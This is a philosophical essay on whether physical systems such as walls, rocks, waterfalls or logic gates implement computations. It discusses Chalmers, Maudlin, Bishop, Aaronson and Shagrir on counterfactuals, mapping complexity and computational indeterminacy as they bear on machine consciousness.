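An advantage of giving each component its own region is that the locations of the regions don't depend on anyone's interpretation. But Chalmers worries that this excludes some real computers. A computer with virtual memory may move an item around and find it with a pointer, which records its current address. He suggests that such a machine first implements a more complicated CSA whose parts stay in place, and that this CSA has a purely mathematical relation to the original.

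Sprevak adds cases in which the components share a space. A system could store them as vibrations of different frequencies in the same place, much as radio stations broadcast through the same air. Early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury and told them apart by their timing. These examples show that the test is too strict, but the wall would not necessarily pass a looser one.

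Sprevak also argues that the test is too lenient. He divides an object into neighbouring regions. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's method it can match any automaton. Sprevak then treats the borders as where the regions exchange inputs and outputs, and maps the borders' physical states onto whatever inputs and outputs the automaton requires. The whole object then goes through the transitions of any CSA we like.

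This works for a single run. The automaton's rules must also hold for combinations that did not occur. Sprevak says that extending the construction to them is "not hard" but does not do it, and Chalmers's growth calculation suggests that it would be very hard. If the regions run through their stages independently, they fail as the two halves of the rock did. If every border passes on a complete record of its neighbour's past, the records grow explosively. If the borders carry just the signals that the automaton requires, the object has the right causal structure. Unless there is another way to build the regions, the objection does not restore the wall argument.

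Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, similarly suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very like those that Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. Chalmers had claimed that having separate components protects even automata without inputs. The example of the two lamps supports him at least in part, since they have no inputs and yet no pair of independent clocks can implement them. A trivial implementation would have to include parts that respond to one another.

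Brown also thinks that a CSA is not a model of computation in the usual sense, because it does not show clearly which algorithm a system follows and because it is too powerful. Chalmers lets a component's next value depend in any way on the whole previous list, so a single rule could turn a list containing two large numbers into one containing their product, without intermediate steps. If the list is infinitely long, a rule could even supply answers that no Turing machine could compute.

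Sprevak similarly objects that a system could satisfy a CSA's rules without working like a Turing machine. A Turing machine has a tape that holds data and a head that controls what happens to the data. To reach square 15,000 from square 1, the head has to move past all the squares in between. A CSA puts the head and the tape on the same list and allows immediate access to any item on it. If Brown and Sprevak are right, Chalmers's account needs further conditions for particular kinds of computer, which would make it harder for a wall to run a program.

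Chalmers faces a more serious difficulty in explaining what makes parts independent, if not their location. Sprevak argues that the explanation cannot be that we treat them as independent, since implementation would then depend on us and Searle would be right for a different reason. Sprevak prefers to appeal to what the parts represent. Chalmers avoids representation because he finds it too poorly understood to explain implementation, and Searle thinks it depends on minds. Sprevak thinks an account of implementation can fairly easily have any two of three virtues (being clear, excluding trivial cases and not mentioning minds), but nobody has yet given one that has all three.

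Even so, few philosophers now defend the simple account that Searle's version of the argument relies on. *Computation in Context*, a 2024 paper, reports that the idea that a matching pattern of transitions is enough for implementation is widely considered untenable. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen responses to the charge that implementation is trivial, the earliest from 1981, and notes that they generally try to save the computational theory of mind by adding constraints on implementation.

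### The wall again

Chalmers holds that we can translate a program in an ordinary programming language into a CSA. For WordStar, the CSA's components would include the memory cells of the computer running it. A small early machine with 64 kilobytes of memory has 524,288 bits. To run WordStar, the wall would need a separate region for each bit, and each region would have to change in response to the others as the program requires, for every combination of 0s and 1s that the rules cover.

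The molecules of a wall affect their neighbours, and heat and vibration spread from one side to the other. But nothing makes a patch of plaster near the floor switch from 0 to 1 exactly when three particular patches near the ceiling hold a certain combination of values. A wall also cannot reproduce the program by recording its own past, since it would have to become more than half a million times larger at every step.

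Chalmers says it is "almost certain" that the wall lacks the required causal organisation, even if we ignore the keyboard and the screen. Plaster and brick would have it only by an extraordinary coincidence. We can find a trace of WordStar in the wall, the sequence of states from one session, but only if we already know that sequence. If implementing a program requires lawful transitions among independent parts, the wall does not run WordStar, however many molecules it contains.

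## Can the wall be excluded by what it would have done, or by how complicated the mapping is?

According to Chalmers, a system runs a program only if it would also have made the right transitions from states and inputs that did not occur. The wall fails this counterfactual condition, so it does not run WordStar. The condition suits word processors because people expect every key to work.

It is less clear that the counterfactual requirement suits experience. Suppose someone has a toothache from 12:00 to 12:05. Whether it hurts seems to depend on what happens in her brain during those five minutes. It would be odd if it also depended on what her brain would have done if a doorbell had rung. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes this worry among fourteen objections to consciousness in digital systems, and summarizes it as computation being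 "counterfactually loaded unlike consciousness". If this difference is real, the wall still fails to run the program of a mind, but that failure may have no bearing on whether the wall has experiences.

### The laziest machine that could have a toothache

The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned the worry into an argument that three claims cannot all be true.

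1. Running a certain program on a certain input is enough for a certain experience, such as a toothache, whatever machine runs it.
2. A system has that experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

He calls claim 3 the supervenience thesis. In its favour, he points out that we can date experiences quite precisely, and that stimulating part of the brain can produce a pain or a visual experience at that moment. He needs only a modest consequence of the thesis, that placing an inert object beside a conscious system does not change the experience if the object has no effect on the system.

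Maudlin asks how little physical activity a machine can have while still running the program. His argument does not rely on the machine being made of strange materials. He finds it baffling that water in pipes could have a toothache, but no more baffling than that neurons can. He also forbids mappings like the one for Putnam's rock, so "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01" does not count as a state of his machine.

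Maudlin starts with a computer called Klara, which could be clockwork and as large as the solar system. Its memory is a row of water troughs, in which full means 1 and empty means 0. A moving head lowers a float into a trough to read it, then fills it, drains it or leaves it alone. Suppose Klara has a toothache when it runs a certain program on a certain input. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order in which the head visits them on that run, and gives Klara a map so that the program still works. If the head has to return to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough further along and joins the two with a pipe. The head now travels from left to right.

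He then describes a second machine, Olympia, beginning with an arm that travels along the same row with a hose. The hose fills each trough that Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks a rod to open the drain of each one Klara would have emptied. The arm makes all of Klara's changes in the right order, but it would make them whatever the troughs contained. Functionalists can deny that the arm has a toothache, because it isn't processing any information.

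Maudlin next supplies the missing counterfactuals. He gives each trough its own copy of Klara, halted by a block of wood in its gears in the state Klara would have reached by that step. He also fixes a float at each trough, at the height the water should have when the arm arrives on this run, and the arm releases the float as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays put. If not, the float moves and pulls a chain that removes the block. The freed copy takes over the computation, and another chain stops the arm.

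Olympia would now respond correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it runs Klara's program. By claim 1, it has a toothache when the arm travels along the row. But on this run the water is always at the expected level, so no float moves and no chain pulls. The copies of Klara stand still, and their gears don't touch. The physical activity is the same as it would be without the copies, and by claim 2 the arm without the copies has no toothache. This contradicts claim 3.

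Two small changes make the result harder to accept. In the first, somebody hangs a thin strip of metal between the gears of every copy, without touching them. The copies would now jam if a chain pulled out their blocks, so Olympia no longer runs the program and, consistent with claim 1, may no longer have a toothache. In the second, the chains slowly rust until they would snap under a pull. At some moment the toothache has to stop, although every part of the machine moves as before. Maudlin imagines the same thing in a brain. Two recordings show every neuron firing at the same times, but somebody cut an unused connection after the first. The functionalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious only during the first recording.

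### Deleting what a robot never uses

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion by removing structure instead of adding it. He begins with an example of Turing's, a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake. But if we know that the brake will stay off for seven seconds, the rules give a single sequence of positions: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. Putnam's method can match a rock's states to a sequence like this.

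Bishop then imagines two robots. R1's program reproduces the detailed organisation of a conscious system. Its camera faces a red square the whole time, and whenever someone asks, R1 reports that the square is red. R2 goes through the same formal states as R1, but gets them from an ordinary physical system such as a rock, under Putnam's mapping. A defender of the counterfactual condition would say that only R1 sees red.

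Bishop then deletes from R1's program, one at a time, the transitions that the robot would have made only if the camera had shown something else. After each deletion, the robot still goes through the same states and gives the same report. When he has finished, a single line of states remains, as in R2. If R1 saw bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must have changed somewhere along the way. But neighbouring robots in the series differ only in one transition that neither makes. Bishop finds it implausible that this difference could change the experience, and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. If running a program gives R1 experiences, then rocks have them too, so he thinks functionalism implies that too many things have minds.

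The argument copies the form of one Chalmers used to support functionalism, in which chips replace a brain's neurons one by one. Each chip would respond to any signal as the old neuron would have, so the brain's organisation stays the same at every stage. According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that the deletions do not preserve organisation, since R1 is sensitive to its input and R2 behaves like a clockwork toy.

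Bishop replies with the example of a damaged robot, R1, which keeps its camera image in a frame store, a memory that its program reads. If a fault freezes a red square in the frame store, R1 will report red whatever is in front of it. But the program receives the same numbers as when R1 was looking at a real red square, so Bishop thinks its experience must also be the same, as when a person hallucinates something red. This is a good reason to think that experience can survive losing contact with the outside world. It is a weaker reason to accept the deletions, because the damaged robot's program is intact and would still respond differently to a different image in the frame store.

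The deletions may also remove more than unused structure. Suppose that at one step the robot adds the numbers in two memory cells, 2 and 3, and writes 5 in another cell. It would have written 6 if the numbers had been 2 and 4. The same circuit does both sums, so we can delete the unused one only by replacing the addition with an instruction to write 5 regardless. The robot still writes 5, but no longer because the cells hold 2 and 3. An ordinary finite-state automaton does not represent this change, but Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton does, as a change in how the parts affect one another on the actual run. To get from R1 to a rock, Bishop therefore has to assume that these causal links do not matter either.

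### Does experience depend only on what happens?

Maudlin does think that causal links matter. In Klara, the contents of a trough cause the machine's next move, whereas in Olympia the arm would have moved on anyway. A slack chain carries information about the water, because it would have moved if the level had been different, but no physical process passes along it. So a functionalist who cares about what causes what can say that Klara has a toothache and Olympia does not. Maudlin concludes, as Searle wanted to, that running a program is not enough for a mind. But he does so without claiming that computation depends on an interpreter, since he relies on facts such as whether a chain would snap, which don't depend on how anyone reads them.

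His view also suggests a way to exclude the wall without the counterfactual condition. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone scatters the neurons of a brain across the universe and attaches a device to each one to stimulate it at the right moment. Every neuron fires when it would have fired in an ordinary brain, but no neuron makes another fire. Maudlin denies that the scattered neurons keep the organisation of the brain. The wall resembles them, because we can label the states of its patches of plaster as the steps of a program, but the patches do not cause one another to go through those states. This approach still relies on counterfactuals, because to say that one neuron made another fire is partly to say that the other would not have fired without it. But these counterfactuals concern connections in use during the run, and do not require machinery that stays idle.

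Functionalists who want to keep the full condition can question whether Olympia runs Klara's program. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computation. Olympia's states look contrived, because the machine counts as being in a given state if either a working copy of Klara is in that state or the arm is passing a certain trough. Chalmers's suggestion that each formal transition should have a uniform causal mechanism might rule out such states.

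They can also appeal to Chalmers's example of a videotape of his life. Almost nobody believes that playing the tape would bring back the experiences, and the counterfactual condition explains why. But the absence of causal links explains it too, since one frame does not produce the next. The example is also more convincing for thinking than for feeling. Maudlin observes that a person's intelligence plausibly depends on what she would do in other situations, whereas her tickles and itches do not seem to.

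Another defence is that unused structure is still physical. In *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley reads Bishop as arguing that functionalists who rely on counterfactuals cannot be physicalists, because they allow two states to differ in experience without differing physically. Chrisley rejects this argument, and the examples support him. Deleting part of a program changes the memory that stores it, and metal strips and rust are physical too. A functionalist can therefore hold that every difference in experience involves a physical difference, as long as differences in idle parts count.

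Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. Taking out a few pins that the ball never touches doesn't change its path, even though the pins are physical and would have affected a ball that started elsewhere. Similarly, he doesn't see how an untouched strip of metal could start or stop a pain.

Claim 3 is therefore the crux, and the evidence does not establish it. Stimulating a brain shows that experience changes when activity changes. To test claim 3, we would have to keep the activity the same and change only the idle connections. The subject's reports could not settle the question, because they are part of the activity and so would stay the same too. Maudlin and Bishop need the premise that idle structure is irrelevant to experience, while functionalists need it to contribute even while idle. The first premise is more natural for a toothache, but functionalists could reply that our intuitions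 come from ordinary brains, in which nobody has separated activity from structure in this way.

### A waterfall that plays chess

Another way to exclude the wall could be to limit which mappings count. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an argument like Searle's, but about a waterfall. The laws of physics take each of many possible starting states of the water to a different final state. If we label each starting state with a chess position, and its final state with a good move in that position, then the waterfall plays excellent chess under those labels.

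The waterfall would even have played well from the other positions on the list, since we labelled all of them. So it passes a simple version of the counterfactual test if we look only at its first and last states. Aaronson asks how we could use it to win a game. We would need one procedure to turn a chess position into a state of the water and another to turn the final state back into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these procedures would have to solve the chess problem themselves.

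Aaronson conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that does not consult it and needs about the same time and memory. The conjecture suggests a test, which is to remove the system and see what we lose. We could play just as well without the waterfall, but if we removed the processor from a chess computer, we would be left with a keyboard and a screen that cannot play. Aaronson says the conjecture, if true, makes it a "perfectly observer-independent" matter that waterfalls have nothing to do with chess. He has not proved it, and a proof would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls.

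Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems among those a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. They couldn't define the hardest problems as those whose answers a polynomial-time algorithm could use to solve every other problem in the class, because such an algorithm could ignore the answers and solve the other problem on its own, so every problem would qualify. One remedy is to allow the algorithm a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, or roughly twenty bits for an input of a million bits. Aaronson thinks philosophers who claim that a waterfall's computation is equivalent to a game of chess should likewise have to give the translation in a system too weak to solve either problem by itself.

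We still have to decide how to write down the states of the water. Aaronson admits he assumes a "reasonable" encoding, one that does not already contain the answers. He compares this with factoring, which becomes trivial if every number is given as a list of its prime factors. No computer scientist would accept that encoding, and he argues that if encoding a problem about waterfalls required solving chess, it would no longer be just a problem about waterfalls. This seems right for extreme cases, but it does not give a general rule for which encodings are reasonable.

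Another difficulty is that complexity theory measures how the number of steps grows across an infinite family of problems, whereas any single case takes a fixed number. Aaronson notes that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as efficient by the usual definition because it is a constant. He replies that such constants seldom mislead computer scientists in practice. But a toothache is a single run. If Maudlin is right that only the activity during that run matters, then how the number of steps would grow over cases that never arise is irrelevant. Aaronson's test therefore still relies on what would have happened in other cases, and adds a limit on how much computation the translation can do.

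### A table as long as the computation

Manheim's *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* applies the argument directly to the wall. He points out that Putnam's method would work just as well on a list of whole numbers: pair the first step of a program with 1, the second with 2, and so on. The rock's changing states are used only to count the steps.

A small computation shows what is wrong. Its rule is to halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and to repeat this until reaching 1. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Suppose we find the sequence in a wall by Putnam's method, and also build a row of five lamps with a circuit that carries out the rule. The wall's states are w₁ to w₈, and in the lamp column 1 means lit and 0 means dark.

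| Second | State of the wall | Number we assign to it | Lamps | Number we read from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ | 3 | 00011 | 3 |
| 2 | w₂ | 10 | 01010 | 10 |
| 3 | w₃ | 5 | 00101 | 5 |
| 4 | w₄ | 16 | 10000 | 16 |
| 5 | w₅ | 8 | 01000 | 8 |
| 6 | w₆ | 4 | 00100 | 4 |
| 7 | w₇ | 2 | 00010 | 2 |
| 8 | w₈ | 1 | 00001 | 1 |

We need only one instruction to interpret the lamps, which is to read the row as a binary number. The wall needs a table with eight separate entries, and we can fill them in only by working out the sequence ourselves. If we start from 27 instead, the sequence takes 111 steps. We would need a longer row of lamps but could read it by the same instruction, while the table for the wall would grow to 112 entries. That table always needs one entry for each number in the sequence, and we could cover up the column for the wall and still read the whole sequence.

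Manheim concludes that the computation takes place where somebody constructs the mapping, not in the wall. A reader in the discussion below the post objected that nobody has to construct it. The mapping doesn't change the popcorn, the reader argued, so if a brain can compute before anyone has mapped its states, a bag of popcorn can too. Manheim answered that it makes no difference if the work was done earlier, just as the delay before a nerve impulse arrives doesn't mean that his fingers do the thinking. This answer covers mappings that someone has already made, but if nobody ever makes the mapping, there is no earlier computation to point to. Manheim would do better to say that a system runs a program only if a simple mapping exists, whether or not anyone writes it down, which would include the lamps and exclude the wall.

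He also argues that mapping every Turing machine onto the integers would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. But to map a finite run, such as the first million steps, we can carry out the steps and record them, whether or not the program would ever stop.

Another reader tried to make "simple" precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. Suppose one string describes a second in the life of a meditator's nervous system, and another describes some sand in a storm. We take the length of the shortest program that produces the meditator's string when given the sand's string, and divide it by the length of the shortest program that does so without it. A result near 0 would mean that the sand's string contains most of the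 information needed, and a result near 1 would mean that it contributes almost nothing. The reader expected a result near 1, but worried that the strings depend on how we choose to describe the two systems. We would presumably choose the descriptions that people find easiest to understand, and the reader could not see how to make that choice without a sentient being.

A third objection was that excluding some interpretations does not solve the general problem of interpreting computation. Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong a word, but stood by the narrower claim that some interpretations can be excluded. He argued that this doesn't require solving the general problem, just as we don't need a definition of fire to point out something that is not on fire.

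### Giving every mapping a weight

Tomasik proposes keeping all the mappings and counting some more than others. He is interested in how much a physical system matters morally. Let c(p, i) be the computation we find in a system p under an interpretation i, and let V be the moral value of that computation. Each interpretation has a weight w, and the weights for a given system add up to 1. The value of the system is then

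value of p = Σᵢ w(p, i) × V(c(p, i)).

Tomasik gives an interpretation more weight if it is simple, if the system follows it reliably under small disturbances, and if the system would also have followed it in other circumstances. He does not require this last condition, because he shares Bishop's worry about unused branches. For simplicity, he suggests a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the interpretation. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an interpretation ten bits longer than another gets 1/1024 as much.

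The number sequence shows that this penalty is milder than it looks. The shortest program for interpreting the wall would ignore the wall, start from 3 and apply the rule, rather than store a table. It would be hardly any longer for a run of 111 steps than for a run of seven. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, regardless of how much time it takes to run. To penalise an interpretation for doing the computation itself, we also have to count time or memory, as Aaronson does.

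Tomasik himself raises a related problem, which is that simple interpretations tend to yield simple computations. Any object robustly implements an automaton that has one state before noon and another after it, so almost everything gets a high weight for such computations. Either these computations have almost no moral value, or the simplest physical processes could together matter more than all people and animals. Tomasik leaves both options open.

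Calculating the weights also requires choosing a programming language, because the value of K depends on the language. The values in any two languages can differ by at most about the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator in each direction is 1,000 bits long, switching languages could raise K by up to about 1,000 bits for one interpretation and lower it by as much for another. The ratio between their weights could then change by a factor of up to about 2²⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰². But if the interpretation on which the wall runs WordStar were 100,000 bits longer than the one for a desktop computer, it would still have far less weight after the switch. A language could have a single symbol for the wall's interpretation, but the translator would then have to contain the whole interpretation, which would make it much longer than 1,000 bits. The choice of language therefore matters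 most when the interpretations are close in length.

We also have to choose how to describe the physical system and how much reliability to give up for simplicity. Physics doesn't settle that trade-off. Tomasik can accept this because he thinks we decide what to count as conscious anyway. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks there is a fact about whether a system is in pain, since two sensible ways of weighing simplicity against reliability could give different answers. These choices don't make computation observer-relative in Searle's sense. Once we have fixed a standard, whether a system meets it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, just as whether a stone weighs more than a kilogram doesn't. But realists about pain would still need a reason to think that one such standard picks out the systems that have experiences, since the length of our description doesn't change anything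 inside the wall.

A measure of simplicity can also rank two mappings equally. We could read the same five lamps with dark as 1 and lit as 0, and the instruction would be just as short. The lamps would then run through 28, 21, 26, 15, 23, 27, 29 and 30, a different computation that follows a different rule.

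## How many computations does one system perform?

The five lamps have two equally simple readings, so excluding walls and rocks does not guarantee that an ordinary device performs only one computation. Most of the debate concerns logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build computers. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

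In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir separates two sources of indeterminacy. We have to sort a device's physical states into groups, such as high and low voltages, and decide which value each group stands for. Either choice can change the computation.

### Swapping the labels

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes a gate that outputs 5 V if both inputs are at 5 V, and 0 V otherwise. The table shows its behaviour under the two possible labellings of the voltages.

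| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 V counts as 1 | If 0 V counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A gate that outputs 5 V only when both inputs are 5 V is an AND gate if 5 V counts as 1, and an OR gate if 0 V counts as 1. If we swap 0 and 1 on every wire in a computer, each AND gate becomes an OR gate and each OR gate becomes an AND gate. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, remains a NOT gate. The machine therefore has a second description with as many gates as the first.

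Bishop and Nasuto conclude that a computational description always depends on an observer's choice of mapping, so computational structure alone cannot ground consciousness. But anyone who has one description of the gate can work out the other without looking at the device again. The same is true of the lamps, where subtracting each number in either sequence from 31 gives the other sequence, so 3 becomes 28 and 10 becomes 21.

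This difference seems unlikely to matter to experience. Chalmers ties the mind to a system's causal organisation, the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not alter that pattern. If a neuron's firing contributes to a toothache, the firing contributes in the same way whether we record it as 1 or as 0. A functionalist can therefore say that both descriptions are of the same computation, at least as far as consciousness is concerned.

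*Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares the problem to one about complex numbers. Both i and −i give −1 when squared, and if we swap them everywhere in algebra, all the equations still hold. The structure of algebra therefore does not determine which of the two is i, just as the structure of the gate does not determine which voltage is 1. This may be a difficulty for mathematicians who want to say what i is, but a functionalist about pain does not need to know which voltage is really 1, because functionalism does not require pain to depend on it.

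The philosopher Frances Egan gives a more general answer in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She argues that once we specify how a gate behaves at each voltage, nothing about its computational description is indeterminate. This is true of the gate, but functionalists need more than a description of voltages, because they think a system of water pipes could have the same experiences. They have to say which abstract pattern matters, and one gate can contain patterns that differ by more than their labels.

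### Moving the threshold

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir constructs such a gate from three voltage ranges: low (below 2.5 V), middle (2.5 to 5 V) and high (5 to 10 V). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The table uses 1 V, 3 V and 7 V to represent the three ranges, and leaves out rows that only swap the two inputs.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
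|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V and 1 V | 1 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 V and 3 V | 3 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1 V and 7 V | 3 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 V and 3 V | 3 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 3 V and 7 V | 3 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 V and 7 V | 7 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if we group the middle range with the low one, and OR if we group it with the high one. This time we cannot translate one description into the other. If we know only that both inputs count as 0 at the 5-volt threshold, we cannot tell whether they were both 1 V or both 3 V. At the 2.5-volt threshold, the output is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

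Both descriptions meet Chalmers's conditions for implementation. Every combination of inputs would reliably cause the right output, including combinations that never occur. The two inputs also arrive on separate wires, so they count as independent parts.

Neither grouping is contrived. Shagrir discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal that physical states grouped together should resemble one another. Putnam's groups fail this test because they collect whatever states the rock happened to be in at 12:00, 12:02 and so on. Shagrir's groups are unbroken ranges of voltage, and each threshold is a single number. A measure of simplicity that excludes the wall would therefore not favor 5 V over 2.5 V.

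### Levels and rivals

A device can perform several computations at once without any puzzle about which is the right one. Chalmers's example is one program running on another, as when an old game runs on software that imitates its console. We can also describe the same process in more or less detail. At the coarsest level, every system, including a rock, implements an automaton with only one state. In the brain, we might describe the traffic between large regions or the firing of single cells. These descriptions are compatible, because a complete account of the finer process determines the coarser one.

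Chalmers suggests a principle on which such levels would not add extra minds. Suppose two automata are each sufficient to produce a system's behaviour, and the system implements the simpler one by implementing the more complex one. The system then has its cognitive properties because it implements the simpler automaton, and the extra structure is irrelevant. On this principle, if a woman has a toothache, the more detailed automaton that her brain also implements does not give her a second one.

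The principle does not settle whether Shagrir's gate computes AND or OR, because both descriptions are coarse versions of a gate with three values and neither is a coarse version of the other. A computer built from such gates could run two computations that have the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. Shagrir calls these automata of the same degree. This is computational indeterminacy, because the computations are at the same level and nothing in the device makes either the right one.

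One remedy would be to consider only the most detailed computation. Scheutz proposes fixing a physical theory, such as circuit theory, that already groups physical states into types. The system then has a characteristic automaton that captures its whole causal structure under that grouping, and the system implements only automata no more complex than this one. Shagrir accepts that this improves on Chalmers's account, but it does not exclude Shagrir's example. The characteristic automaton of his gate is the three-valued one, and anything that implements it also implements AND and OR.

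A functionalist could add that only the characteristic automaton counts towards having a mind. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, because a person would then not count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. He also thinks the choice of physical theory is a problem for functionalists, though not for computer scientists, who can pick a grouping that suits their purposes. Functionalists are trying to explain what it is to have a mind, so they cannot choose a grouping just to make people count as thinkers and rocks as non-thinkers.

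### Two minds in one brain

Chalmers does not think the possibility of several minds in one system is a reason to give up the theory. If a powerful future computer ran two independent programs, each sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds. He therefore suggests ascribing mental properties to a physical system paired with an automaton it implements, rather than to the system alone, so that two minds can share one system.

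He uses the same idea to answer the Chinese Room. The man's brain implements one automaton, and the marks on paper he moves around implement another. If the second automaton is of the right kind, there are two minds in the room, and the man's failure to understand Chinese is not evidence about whether the other mind does. This way of counting keeps consciousness objective, because the number of minds in the room does not depend on which automaton we choose to talk about.

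Taken literally, a gate paired with AND and the same gate paired with OR are different pairs, even when the only difference is a swap of labels. Every computer with one mind would then automatically have a second. To avoid this, automata that differ only in their labels have to count as the same. Shagrir's three-range gate would still perform two computations under any such refinement.

His argument for two minds depends on building larger systems from such gates. We have to keep the same threshold throughout, so a row of his AND/OR gates computes either all ANDs or all ORs. To get other combinations, he introduces a second kind of gate, which computes AND at both thresholds because its output is in the same range as the lower of its two inputs. If we alternate the two kinds, starting with the second, a row of four gates performs AND, AND, AND, AND at the 5-volt threshold and AND, OR, AND,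 OR at the 2.5-volt threshold. Suppose that each gate combines the previous output with a new input, and that the first gate starts with 7 V.

| Gate | Voltages in | Voltage out | At the 5-volt threshold | At the 2.5-volt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND at both thresholds | 7 V and 3 V | 3 V | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| AND or OR | 3 V and 1 V | 3 V | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| AND at both thresholds | 3 V and 7 V | 3 V | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
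| AND or OR | 3 V and 1 V | 3 V | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

Shagrir argues that we could build a brain-sized system in this way. If some automaton is sufficient for a mind, the laws of nature would allow a system that implements that automaton at one threshold and a different automaton of the same degree at the other. The second might also be sufficient for a mind. He also imagines a system that implements the same automaton twice, in different states. In a single run, it would have one experience of a wholly red ball in front of it and another of a wholly blue ball. These experiences would belong to two minds, and neither mind need be aware of the other.

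In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), Shagrir draws three objections to computational functionalism from this result, one of them about knowledge. He describes the extra minds as deluded and epiphenomenal, meaning they would be wrong about the world and have no effect on it. A person could then wonder whether her own mind was one of them. That doubt is uncomfortable, but people can also wonder whether they are dreaming, and allowing such doubts does not make a theory false.

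Another objection is that the result threatens the supervenience of the mental on the physical, the principle that there can be no mental difference without a physical one, because one physical state goes with two different experiences. Chalmers could reply that any exact duplicate of the system would have the same two minds, so its physical state would still determine which experiences occur in it.

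Shagrir's remaining objection, that computation could no longer provide the foundation for a science of the mind, is harder to dismiss. If a researcher discovered a computation sufficient for a mind and found it in someone's brain, she would not yet know whether that computation belonged to the person answering her questions.

### From four gates to a brain

Shagrir says he has no proof that his construction extends to minds, partly because nobody knows which automata are sufficient for a mind. A more basic difficulty is that no gate can be NAND at both thresholds. A NAND gate gives 0 only if both inputs are 1, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. Suppose both inputs are 3 V. At the 5-volt threshold, they are both 0, so the output has to be 1, which means above 5 V. At the 2.5-volt threshold, they are both 1, so the same output has to be 0, which means below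 2.5 V.

Shagrir describes a gate that is supposed to be NAND at the lower threshold and XOR at the upper one, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 3 V, the gate's output is in the middle range, which counts as 1 at the lower threshold, but NAND requires 0 there. A different design would not help, because any gate with three ranges that is NAND at one threshold must have a constant output at the other. The same is true of NOT gates. So wherever one computation reverses a signal, the other's output no longer depends on that signal. Brains rely heavily on something similar to this reversal, since many neurons reduce the activity of the cells they connect to.

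Four ranges would solve the problem. From lowest to highest, they can stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the first digit used for one computation and the second for the other. Any two gates can then share the same hardware, including two NAND gates in different states. Some memory chips store two digits in each cell this way, as one of four voltage levels. But to read the second digit, we have to group the first range with the third and the second with the fourth. Each group then has a gap in it, so Godfrey-Smith's requirement of physical similarity might exclude them.

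A machine of this kind would also be less puzzling, because each wire would carry two independent signals. It would resemble Chalmers's computer with two programs, and anyone who expects two minds in that computer has little reason to reject them in this machine. Shagrir's conclusion that one system could have two minds still holds if functionalism is true and we allow such groupings, but it becomes a claim about machines deliberately designed to do two jobs.

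Ordinary digital hardware is much harder to read as performing a second computation. Its gates push each signal close to one of two voltages, so small shifts in the threshold don't change the computation. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that as a system becomes more complex, fewer computational functions are consistent with its behaviour. A reading has to fit every gate at once, and a threshold that gives one gate a new function may make a neighbouring gate unreliable.

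In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica (2023) claims to prove that a whole computer performing one computation also performs alternative ones. He argues that what we believe a computer does is a convention, and that it seems objective only because we anchor it in the user interface. He concludes that a computer cannot have an unambiguous thought, even about a number. The label swap already shows that alternative conventions exist for a machine of any size. But an alternative threatens functionalism about consciousness only if it meets the causal conditions and differs from the original by more than a change of names.

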